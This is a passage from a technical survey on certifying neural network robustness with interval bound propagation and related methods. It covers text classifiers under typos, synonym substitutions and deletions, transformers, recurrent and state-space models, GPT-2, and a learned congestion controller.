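Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. In their character experiments, a typo replaces a character with one next to it on an American keyboard. With at most three typos, an SST sentence has up to 1,436,026 variants, few enough to check them all and get the exact robust accuracy.

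| Training, SST characters, up to three typos | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On IBP bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The network trained on attacks does slightly better than the IBP-trained network against HotFlip, the attack in the table. But for almost half of all test sentences, the exhaustive check finds a change that fools the attack-trained network and that HotFlip missed. For example, HotFlip failed on "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" flips the label. HotFlip also supplied the training examples, so the network may have learned to resist that particular search.

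The difference was much smaller for word substitutions. With up to three synonym substitutions, an SST sentence has at most 5,136 variants, and the exact robust accuracy was 76.5% with IBP training and 74.6% with training on attacks. An attack is less likely to miss the worst variant when there are fewer variants. On AG News with two typos, the exact robust accuracy was 87.1% with IBP training and 81.6% with training on attacks.

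These accuracies show that IBP training makes networks robust, but they don't measure how much IBP can prove. Huang and colleagues found that IBP certified nearly as many sentences as the exhaustive check on networks trained with IBP, but that its bounds were very loose on other networks. They suspected that part of the looseness came from the embedding, because the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart and the simplex multiplies that distance by d.

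To test this, they switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. IBP then certified substantially more examples. The largest gain was 33.2%, for an ordinarily trained network and a single substitution. Exact robust accuracy also rose, but clean accuracy fell slightly. Better vectors can recover some certificates without IBP training, although the classifier has to be trained on the new vectors.

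### Deleting words

A classifier can also be too insensitive to changes. A network trained on SNLI gave an 86.4% probability that the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implies the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some words from the premise raised that probability to 91.9%, although the remaining words provided less evidence.

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, turn this into a property. Let ŷ be the label that the network predicts for the full text x. The property is

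P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from the premise.

The specification requires that deleting words not make the network more confident in its original answer. The label may change, because deleting a word such as "not" can change the right answer.

The texts x′ differ in length, but IBP can handle them because the decomposable attention model compares the words of the two sentences and then sums one vector per word, so the later layers always receive the same number of inputs. Welbl and colleagues calculate the exact effect of deleting each single word, take the smallest and largest result in every coordinate, and extend these bounds to deletions of several words. They then run IBP through the remaining layers and compare the upper bound on the probability of ŷ with its value for the full text.

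In the table below, an example counts as verified if the network labels it correctly and IBP proves the property. The search figure is the share of examples that the network labels correctly and for which a heuristic search found no violation.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Verified | No violation found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary | 77.22% | 2.83% | 3.36% |
| SNLI, on search results | 76.09% | 5.48% | 23.76% |
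| SNLI, on IBP bounds | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.26% |
| MNLI, ordinary | 60.00% | 7.77% | 8.77% |
| MNLI, on IBP bounds | 44.95% | 17.44% | 19.07% |

The verified shares are low mostly because of the networks themselves, not the bounds. For the ordinary SNLI network, only 3.36% of examples were both labelled correctly and free of any violation that the search could find, so even a complete verifier could not have verified a larger share. On MNLI, which has longer premises from more varied sources, IBP training more than doubled the verified share but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33% accuracy.

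Looseness did matter for the network trained on search results. Welbl and colleagues checked every possible deletion for texts of up to 12 tokens. With the search-trained network, the property held for 31.90% of these texts, but IBP proved it for only 5.13%. With the IBP-trained network, the property held for 20.68%, and IBP proved it for 19.29%. On short texts, training on attacks therefore produced the more robust network, but interval bounds could hardly certify it. For typos on SST, by contrast, the IBP-trained network was more robust under exhaustive checking.

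### Why a box cannot hold general edits

The Levenshtein distance, the standard measure of how much two texts differ, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives two reasons why IBP cannot handle this distance directly. First, a box has a fixed number of coordinates, while insertions and deletions change the length of the text. Second, if any character may replace any other, the box at each position must contain the whole alphabet. The input set then includes every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of them the same label.

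Padding all texts to the same length does not solve the problem, because inserting one word at the start moves every later word one position to the right. The box at each position would then also have to contain the vector of the word before it. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists IBP among the methods that cover insertion, deletion and reordering. Jia and colleagues certify only against substitutions and leave insertions and deletions to future work.

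A verifier can also draw the box later in the network, as with synonyms. Many convolutional classifiers have a pooling layer, which combines the values from all positions into a list of fixed length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the network up to this layer on every text within one edit and drew a box around the results. But a single edit can produce up to 85,686 variants of an AG News text, compared with 722 for a single keyboard typo. The method took slightly longer than running the whole network on every variant, which gives an exact answer.

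It is also limited to one edit. Two substitutions at different positions change the input by the sum of their separate changes, which is why Huang and colleagues could multiply the distances by d. An insertion shifts the text after it, so the effects of two insertions do not add up.

### Lipschitz bounds

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the box altogether. Their method, LipsLev, computes a number G such that one edit can change the classification margin by at most G. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. The prediction provably survives any number of edits up to

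margin / G, rounded down,

using the smallest such value over the other classes. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, the certificate covers two edits. A number like G is called a Lipschitz constant.

LipsLev computes G by multiplying together one factor from each layer. The embedding's factor is the length of the longest vector among the characters' vectors and the differences between them, because an edit inserts, removes or replaces a vector. A convolution's factor is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices it applies to neighbouring positions. The last factor is the size of the difference between the two classes' output weights. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at or below 1.

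The product assumes that every layer amplifies the edit as much as it can. The worst cases for different layers may never occur together, so this bound can be loose for much the same reason as IBP's. The table below compares the methods on the most accurate LipsLev network for each dataset. All figures except those in the last column are for a single-character edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | IBP | LipsLev | LipsLev, two edits |
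|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 100.00% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 68.67% |

LipsLev is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods. On AG News it took about 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 32 seconds for IBP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IBP, because these networks were trained for a small G, not for tight interval bounds. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

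The restriction on G greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, networks had a clean accuracy of 63% to 67% with the restriction and 86% to 89% without it. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 55.7%. LipsLev also applies only to convolutional networks, and the experiments used a single convolutional layer. Extending it to transformers is difficult because a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant and usually reads groups of characters instead of single ones.

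### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, built from the original one. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly changed copies of a text, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with large transformers.

For edits, the random change can consist of deleting each word with probability p. Suppose the network labels a review positive in a share m of all random deletions. If an attacker inserts a word, the random deletion removes that word with probability p, and what remains is a random deletion of the original review. The share of positive labels is therefore still at least p·m. If the attacker replaces a word, deletions that keep the original word account for at most 1 − p of the share m. The remaining part, at least m − (1 − p), is the same for both reviews. For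 d edits of one kind, the new share is at least

p^d · m after insertions, and m − 1 + p^d after replacements.

With two classes, the smoothed label stays the same as long as this share is above one half. For p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, six insertions leave at least 0.526 and six replacements at least 0.521, but seven of either could bring the share below one half. A larger m hardly helps, because 0.9^7 is below one half. Raising p to 0.95 increases the limit to 13 edits, but the network must then classify texts from only a twentieth of their words.

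*CERT-ED* (2024) uses the same deletion rate for every text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate for longer texts, which can lose a larger fraction of their words and still be understandable. For a text of n words, the rate is the larger of a minimum rate and 1 − k/n, so a long text keeps about k words on average. An insertion then changes the deletion rate of every other word, so the simple formulas no longer apply. AdaptDel instead computes how far the share could fall for the worst network consistent with the observed share.

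Their base network was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. On IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, a minimum rate of 50% gave a clean accuracy of 94.6% and certified an average of 0.34 word edits. Raising the minimum rate to 95% lowered accuracy to 85.3% and raised the average to 4.26 edits. Detecting spam needs fewer words, and at the same 95% minimum rate, accuracy on SpamAssassin, a set of emails, was 97.7%, with an average of 11.58 edits certified. Misclassified texts count as zero in these averages.

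These guarantees are probabilistic. Nobody can run the network on all possible deletions of a long text, so AdaptDel estimates the share m from 4,000 random ones and computes a confidence bound. Each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence, so up to 50 of 1,000 certificates could be false on average, although the actual number may be much lower. More samples can reduce this risk but not remove it. An IBP certificate does not have this risk, provided that the program handles rounding correctly.

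The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, which takes every possible deletion into account. In practice, the program estimates the most common label from a sample of 1,000 deletions. When the vote is close, this estimate can differ from the label the certificate covers.

Earlier smoothing methods covered edits less directly. Zhang and colleagues randomize the input differently for each attack. For example, they randomly reorder words to defend against reordering and add random noise to the embedding vectors to defend against insertions. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues object that a certificate measured in embedding space typically does not cover even one arbitrary edit. More recently, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the bounds behind *CERT-ED* to derive a certificate for insertions that takes less computation. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds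 on average over inputs rather than for each text.

### Comparing the guarantees

Certified accuracies for these methods cannot be ranked because they refer to different perturbation sets. In one review, the attack of Jia and colleagues changed 15 words, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". A substitution box covers this rewrite if every new word is an allowed substitute. A smoothing certificate for four edits does not cover 15 changes, but it does cover inserting any word anywhere in the review, which the substitution box excludes.

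The methods also suit different networks. IBP gave its best results on shallow networks trained for the purpose, such as the convolutional network with 81% clean accuracy on IMDB. Smoothing gave RoBERTa a guarantee at 85% clean accuracy, but it evaluates the network thousands of times for each text. IBP took three seconds to check 300 SNLI examples against deletions from the premise, one second longer than it took to classify them.

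When the perturbation set is small, the best way to verify a classifier may be to test every member of the set. An SST sentence with up to three synonym substitutions has at most 5,136 variants, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer. This is practical once per sentence but far too slow to repeat at every training step, where IBP still has the advantage.

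## Recurrent networks, transformers and long contexts

Language models are harder to bound than shallow text classifiers because they multiply quantities that depend on the same words, and because they apply many layers or time steps, each of which can widen the intervals further.

### Products, dot products and softmax

A transformer combines words through attention. Three affine maps turn each word's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of word j for word i is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of their length. The softmax function then turns the scores a_1, …, a_n into positive weights that sum to 1:

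s_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n)).

The output for word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

A dot product is a sum of products, so IBP bounds each one with the four-corner rule given earlier and adds up the lower bounds and the upper bounds. For the softmax, each weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. If each score a_k lies in [l_k, u_k], the bounds on s_j are therefore

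lower: e^(l_j) / (e^(l_j) + Σ e^(u_k))
upper: e^(u_j) / (e^(u_j) + Σ e^(l_k)),

where the sums run over all k other than j. These bounds are exact for any single weight when the scores fill a box. Bounding the numerator and the denominator separately would also be sound, but much looser. For two scores in [−1, 1] it gives an upper bound of 3.69 on a weight, while the rule above gives 0.88.

The box around all the weights is still loose because it includes weights that don't sum to 1. In a text of 32 words where every score lies in [−1, 1], each weight lies between 0.0043 and 0.19, and the upper bounds add up to 6.2. If every word has the value 1, the output is exactly 1, but IBP puts it between 0.14 and 6.2.

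### An attention layer with two words

A small example shows three places where interval bound propagation loses dependencies in attention. Let word 1 be the pair (x, 3), with x between −1 and 1, and let word 2 be (0, 1). Each word's query and key are both its first number, and its value is the sum of its two numbers. The values are then x + 3 and 1. Word 1's scores are x·x for itself and x·0 = 0 for word 2.

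IBP multiplies [−1, 1] by [−1, 1] to get [−1, 1] for the first score, so both weights lie in [0.27, 0.73]. The first value lies in [2, 4] and the second is 1, so IBP bounds the output between 0.27·2 + 0.27·1 = 0.81 and 0.73·4 + 0.73·1 = 3.66. This lower bound is loose, because a weighted average of the two values cannot be less than the smaller one, which is 1.

| Facts used | Bounds on the output |
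|---|---|
| IBP | [0.81, 3.66] |
| The weights sum to 1 | [1.27, 3.19] |
| Also, x·x is never negative | [1.50, 3.19] |
| True range | [1.73, 3.19] |

The gap between 1.50 and 1.73 remains because the weight and the value depend on the same x. The value of word 1 is lowest at x = −1, where its weight is 0.73, but the bound combines that value with a weight of 0.5, which occurs only at x = 0.

With longer query and key vectors, the bound also loses precision because it misses cancellation between coordinates. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the exact quadratic part of a score with the bound from multiplying the queries and keys coordinate by coordinate. The exact expression adds the coordinates' contributions before taking absolute values, while the bound takes absolute values first. The same loss occurs between two ordinary layers.

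### How looseness grows with depth

The wide output intervals of one attention layer become the input of the next, which produces wider score intervals and even looser bounds on the attention weights. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. IBP adds the widths of the input and output intervals even if changes in the input and output always cancel.

Layer normalisation is another difficulty. It subtracts the mean of a word's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which can be almost zero if the box contains a point where all coordinates are nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, typically 0.00001, but the division can still multiply an interval's width by about 316.

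In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verification method for transformers and measured how quickly IBP fails on them. They trained sentiment classifiers of one to three layers from scratch, omitting division by the standard deviation from the normalisation to tighten the bounds. For ten correctly classified sentences, they let one word's vector vary and found the largest radius within which each method could prove that the label stays the same. They used the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label as an upper limit on that radius.

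The table gives average radii for restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, when every coordinate of the word vector may vary independently.

| Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Adding a second layer reduces the radius that IBP proves by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third reduces it by a further factor of about 310. The upper limit rises slightly over the same range, so the networks did not become more fragile. The radius from linear bounds shrinks by only a factor of two or three per added layer, but it is still just 3% of the upper limit for three layers, down from 27% for one.

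### Tighter bounds on attention

Shi and colleagues bound each product of two varying quantities between two planes, using the lower plane given earlier for CROWN and a matching upper one. They split the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each step in turn.

Running CROWN backwards through attention is slow because every word's output depends on every other word. "Robustness Verification for Transformers" therefore carries linear formulas forward through the attention layers and works backwards only through the rest. On smaller networks, this method took about 24 seconds, compared with about 140 for a fully backward pass, and gave almost the same certified radii.

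A single plane is not always tighter than an interval. In the two-word example, the lower plane for x·x is −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, while IBP's lower bound is −1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a second plane, which here is 2x − 1. The larger of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, and it equals

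−2x − 1 + ReLU(4x).

This form lets a verifier reuse existing methods for bounding a ReLU. Here, replacing ReLU(4x) with its lower line 2x leaves the constant −1, so the bound is as good as IBP's again. Liu and colleagues found that this tightened the bounds on most of 1,400 verification tasks, using small classifiers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of the BERT transformer.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes instead, deriving rules for dot products and the softmax in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. Their verifier, DeepT, certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. It was also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

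The bounds on the softmax can also be tightened. *GaLileo* bounds the softmax as a single function of all the scores instead of a chain of simpler steps, and achieves radii up to 3.24 times those of the 2020 method in similar time.

### The attempt on BERT

BERT is a transformer trained on a large collection of text, and its standard version has 12 layers. Shi and colleagues considered it too hard to verify tightly. If each layer after the third reduced IBP's radius by another factor of 300, the radius for 12 layers would be about 10^−32, far too small to be useful.

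Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried IBP on BERT. The perturbation set allowed synonym substitutions at every position in a review. A shallow convolutional network with IBP reached a certified accuracy of 83.8% on Yelp and 68.6% on IMDB film reviews. For BERT, they list the result as "N.A." on both datasets. They attribute this to bounds that grow exponentially with depth until they are useless, but do not report how wide the bounds were or whether training on them also failed.

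Their own method uses IBP only on a shallow encoder, where it works. The encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far synonym substitutions can move that vector. The method then adds random noise to the vector and passes it through a small decoder to BERT. Randomised smoothing gives a radius within which the most common label under noise cannot change, and the text is certified if that radius exceeds the IBP bound. Certified accuracy was 90.6% on Yelp and 76.5% on IMDB. Each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence and takes about 30,000 runs of the noisy classifier.

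### Recurrent networks with gates

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. In the LSTM, a common type, one step is

c_t = f·c_(t−1) + i·g
h_t = o·tanh(c_t).

Here f, i and o are gates between 0 and 1, and g is a candidate for the new content. The network computes all four from the current token and the previous output h_(t−1). IBP therefore uses the interval for h_(t−1) four times and treats the four results as independent before multiplying them.

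In a GRU, a gated cell simpler than the LSTM, the bounds can grow because IBP bounds each term of the update separately. The new state is a weighted average, a·h + (1 − a)·g, where h is the old state, g is the candidate and a is the gate. Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, h lies between −r and r, and g equals h. The state then does not change, but IBP bounds each term by 0.6r and puts the new state between −1.2r and 1.2r. The interval grows by a fifth at every step until the activation functions, whose outputs cannot exceed 1, stop the growth. By then the bound is useless because the interval contains nearly every possible state.

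Xie and Alanwar measured this growth in trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs. For the typical document, a small disturbance of the state shrank over time in the real network but grew by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per token in the interval calculation. They also perturbed a single token and searched for the largest radius that provably left the prediction unchanged. When that token was 16 steps before the end, the radius IBP certified was at most about a ten-thousandth of its radius for the last token, and at 128 steps IBP could not certify any radius.

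Smaller perturbations only delay the failure. At a growth factor of 2.3 per token, making the perturbation a thousand times smaller delays it by about eight tokens. Xie and Alanwar use an LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates to prove that the problem can occur at any perturbation size. The LSTM's true states stay within a range proportional to the perturbation, but IBP's interval always ends up at least 0.94 wide, out of a maximum of 2.

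Tighter methods give useful bounds over longer distances. At a distance of 64 tokens, CROWN kept at least a tenth of its last-token radius on every document tested, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute. Zonotopes with up to 2,048 variables kept at least a tenth on most documents at a distance of 128 tokens with the GRU and 512 with the LSTM. It is still unknown whether any fixed-size representation of sets can bound gated cells over unlimited time.

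### Recurrent layers that suit boxes

Some newer recurrent layers avoid the problem because their coefficients do not depend on the state. Mamba, a state-space model, updates each number in its state by

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + u_t,

where a_t is between 0 and 1. Within a layer, the network computes a_t and u_t from the current token and a few tokens before it, never from h. The minGRU, a simplified GRU, has the same form.

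Boxes suit this update because each number in the state evolves separately, so the update doesn't rotate the box. Also, since a_t is never negative, a larger old state never gives a smaller new one, so the ends of the old interval map to the ends of the new one. Xie and Alanwar prove that if a_t and u_t can take any values in their intervals, independently at each step, IBP with exact interval products returns exactly the range of possible states after any number of steps.

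The intervals for a_t and u_t can themselves be loose. In a minGRU, u_t equals (1 − a_t)·v_t, where v_t is computed from the input. If a_t lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v_t between −1 and 1, the true state never leaves [−1, 1]. IBP treats a_t and u_t as independent, so its radius follows the rule r → 0.6r + 0.6 and settles at 1.5. The bound ends up 50% too wide but does not keep growing. This fits the earlier finding that looseness in such models hardly changed with the length of the text.

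Some state-space models have complex coefficients, which rotate the state as well as shrinking it. Unlike disks, boxes wrap under this rotation, as explained earlier. For fixed coefficients and a single real input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains all reachable states. This guarantee fails if the coefficients vary with the input, and nobody has yet found a set shape that solves this case.

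### Certificates for contexts of any length

A document may follow a long context of other text, which an attacker may also be able to change. Most verifiers for sequence models process one fixed length at a time, so longer inputs take more computation. Xie and Alanwar give a certificate for a document preceded by any number of copies of the same passage, where each copy can be altered differently.

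Suppose a single state variable x is updated to ax + u at every step, where a is 0.9 and u lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A state in [9, 11] then stays in [9, 11], because 0.9·9 + 0.9 = 9 and 0.9·11 + 1.1 = 11. The state approaches this interval from any starting point, so the interval bounds the effect of an infinitely long context. For a passage of many tokens, the method combines the tokens' updates into one and finds the interval that this combined update leaves unchanged. In a network with several layers, each layer's intervals become the next layer's inputs. The computation takes a fixed number of passes through the passage.

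The interval [9, 11] covers only the infinite limit. A state that starts at zero is still near 1 after one step, so a certificate for every number of copies, including none, must also contain all the intermediate states. In the example, the centre of the interval moves from 0 to 10 and its radius never exceeds 1, so the combined interval is [−1, 11], six times as wide as [9, 11].

That extra width greatly reduces the number of documents that can be certified. On ordinarily trained models with perturbations of 10^−8, the certificate for the infinite limit succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of documents, while the certificate for every number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5%. When words could change to synonyms, neither certificate succeeded on any document for these models.

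### Training for long contexts

Ordinary IBP training does not reliably solve this, because it computes bounds on documents of limited length. In Mamba and the minGRU, the factor that controls how much a state variable remembers also controls how much it takes in. Suppose h_t = a·h_(t−1) + (1 − a)·v_t, with v_t between −1 and 1. After n tokens, the radius of the interval for h_t is 1 − a^n. For a = 0.9999 and n = 512, this is 0.05, but it approaches 1 as the context grows. Training can therefore lower the loss by making a variable change more slowly, without making the network more robust to long contexts.

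In Xie and Alanwar's first study, Mamba and minGRU models trained with standard IBP lost their certificates for infinite contexts. Most of these failures came from variables whose memory was longer than the 512-token training documents. In a second study, they added the bound for every number of copies to the training loss and limited each variable's memory to about 512 tokens. The task was to classify IMDB reviews under synonym substitutions, with three training runs for each method.

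This worked well for the minGRU model. Average clean accuracy was 83.7%, and 72.2% of documents had a certificate for every number of copies, only 2.8 points fewer than for the document alone. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points, and two of the three runs ended below 78%. A gentler training schedule without a special loss preserved 78.5% of Mamba's certificates for infinite contexts, so the collapse in the first study was partly due to the schedule.

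The models with limited memory achieved this robustness partly by forgetting. When 4,096 neutral words followed the review, the models' output contained no detectable evidence of it. On a separate task that required memory, only a looser limit, twice the span to be remembered, preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

Xie and Alanwar also tested a certificate that holds for every context made from a given set of tokens, in any order and of any length. With a single repeated token, it covered 85.5% of documents for Mamba and 75.7% for the minGRU, but with sets of 8 or 64 tokens it covered none. All these models had two layers of width 64 and no pretraining.

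### Certificates for generative models

One property that could be verified for a generative language model is that the first token it generates stays the same when the input changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million parameters. They used constrained polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of the shared variables and adding equations. The products represent the dot product of a query and a key exactly, and the equations express constraints such as the attention weights summing to 1.

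Every coordinate of every token's vector could change by up to 0.002. The method showed that the model's chosen token stayed ahead of the others in its top 20 in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of all others in the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 of 50 cases.

These results are not strict proofs, because the reported rates rely on a sampled error estimate. The method approximates the layers by a linear function around the original input and estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, with a safety factor of 2. Zhang and colleagues call the framework sound because a rigorous formula for the error exists and attacks found no counterexample. On a small test network, however, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the value from that formula, so using the formula would probably eliminate many of the certificates.

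They also certified a more limited property inside the model, namely that an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. The last column shows how often an attack failed to break the property, which is an upper limit on how often any method could prove it.

| Model and layer | Radius | IBP | CROWN | Polynomial zonotopes | Unbroken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 52.3% | 43.5% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
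| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 26.9% | 0.2% | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The zonotope results for the first layer do not depend on the sampled estimate. IBP did better than CROWN in all three rows because CROWN's linear bounds on the softmax became extremely loose in these wide networks. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each input took about 45 minutes.

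The first-layer certificates also showed a difference between two attention heads that earlier researchers had said both detect repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, one head kept its target in all 60 test sentences, while the other kept its target in only one sentence.

GPT-2 medium may not be the largest generative model with such a certificate. Xie and Alanwar cite *ZonoGPT*, another 2026 paper, which proposes a set shape for verifying large GPT models. Work on other properties includes *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which proposes formal certificates of fairness for language models.

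Models in everyday use are much larger than GPT-2. Even GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them, because standard implementations of IBP and CROWN keep all their matrices on a single graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapt techniques from large-scale training to spread these matrices over several processors. This helps accommodate larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

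The certified property is also much weaker than a user would want. A radius of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate does not cover changing even one word. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that even a larger radius would cover only substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps. And the certificate applies to only one of the hundreds of tokens in an ordinary answer.

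## Certifying single outputs of controllers, sensors and physical models

A controller reads measurements and chooses an action, often many times a second. Its simplest properties concern a single choice. For example, the action may have to stay within a permitted range, or it may have to stay almost the same despite a small sensor error. A network that estimates a physical quantity can have a similar property, such as a limit on its error. Because each of these properties concerns a single evaluation of the network, proving it does not require a model of what happens next.

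Interval bounds suit these problems better than they suit text. If each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 1%, independently of the others, the possible readings fill a box exactly, whereas the box around a word's synonyms is mostly empty. The networks can also be small, and those described below for congestion control, radio communication and fuel measurement have only one to three hidden layers. Properties that compare two quantities that rise and fall together are harder to certify because dependency loss is large.

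### A congestion controller

A server sending data over the internet limits how much can be in transit at once, and this limit is called the congestion window. If the window is too large, packets wait in a queue at the slowest link and some get lost. If it is too small, part of the link's capacity goes unused. TCP Cubic, a widely used rule, adjusts the window by a fixed formula. Orca, a learned controller, adds a neural network that modifies the window Cubic computes.

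Canopy trains a controller like Orca with feedback from IBP. Its developers first called it C3, and the figures below are for C3. LDOS, a research project at the University of Texas at Austin, lists Canopy in its *Publications and Related Works* as published at the EuroSys conference in April 2026.

The developers tested two properties, with queuing delay measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The performance property has two parts:

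- If the delay has been between 0.75 and 1 for the past k time steps, the window must not grow.
- If the delay has been between 0 and 0.25 for the past k time steps, the window must not shrink.

The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the observed delay changes the window by at most 1%.

To check the first part at a given time step, the program replaces each of the last k delay readings with the interval [0.75, 1]. It uses IBP to propagate these intervals through the network and then through the formula that combines the network's output with Cubic's window, and then subtracts the previous window. If the upper end of the resulting interval is zero or less, the window cannot grow for any delays in the range.

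Only the delay is an interval. All other inputs keep the values observed at that moment, so the certificate does not cover other network conditions, and the program needs a new certificate at every time step. As with synonyms, the box may contain combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a delay near the maximum together with other readings from an almost empty link.

C3 tightens the bounds by splitting the input range into parts, five during training and 50 during evaluation. Each extra part requires another pass through the calculation, which slows training. Orca completed 29.6 training epochs per second, while C3 completed 17.7 with one part, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten.

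During training, the controller earns a reward for partly satisfying a property. The reward is 1 if the whole output interval is permitted, 0 if none of it is, and otherwise the permitted fraction of the interval. Suppose the previous window was 100 packets, Cubic again proposes 100, and IBP shows that the network multiplies this by something between 0.90 and 1.02. The change in the window then lies in [−10, 2]. If the window must not grow, 10 of these 12 units are permitted, so the reward is 0.83. For the performance property, C3 averages the rewards for the two parts. The total reward is

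(1 − λ)·(ordinary reward) + λ·(verifier reward),

with λ = 0.25 for the best version.

A fraction gives the learning algorithm more guidance than a result of "proved" or "not proved". However, it is not the probability that the property holds, and it can be higher for the worse of two controllers. If the window must not grow, an output interval of [0.1, 0.2] scores 0 and [−1, 1] scores 0.5, although the second allows a larger violation.

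The evaluation of C3 used 22 emulated links, 18 with synthetic changes in capacity and four based on real-world recordings. A time step counts as fully certified if IBP proves the property on all 50 parts.

| Property | Share of time steps fully certified, C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Large delay: window does not grow | 0.50–0.66 | 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share |
| Small delay: window does not shrink | 0.62–0.71 | 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share |
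| 5% error in delay: window changes by at most 1% | 0.44–0.70 | Orca's share is below 0.05 |

For large delays, between a third and a half of the time steps are not fully certified. Either the controller violates the property there or the bounds are too loose. The share of individual parts certified, 0.54 to 0.69, is only slightly higher than the share of steps fully certified, so most of the 50 parts are uncertified on the remaining steps. This suggests that the controller often enlarges the window when it should not, but only an attack that finds such cases could confirm it.

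C3 usually kept delays shorter than Orca did, whether or not it was certified. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% shorter on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% shorter on links with large ones. But its use of the available bandwidth was 7.5% lower on highly variable links with large buffers. When the developers added random errors of up to 5% to the observed delay, Orca's use of bandwidth fell by up to 18% and C3's by at most 2%.

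Loose bounds also affected what the controller learned. When training used the whole range as one part, the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as long as with five parts. Ten parts shortened delays by a further 27% but lowered bandwidth use. The ordinary reward alone does not encourage these properties. As Orca trained, its ordinary reward rose while its verifier reward fell.

### When a sensor error cannot change the action

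Many controllers choose from a short list of actions. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common type in reinforcement learning, estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest value. IBP can bound every action's value over all readings within a given sensor error. If the lower bound on the chosen action's value is above the upper bounds for all the other actions, the error cannot change the choice. This is the same test as for a classifier, with actions in place of classes.

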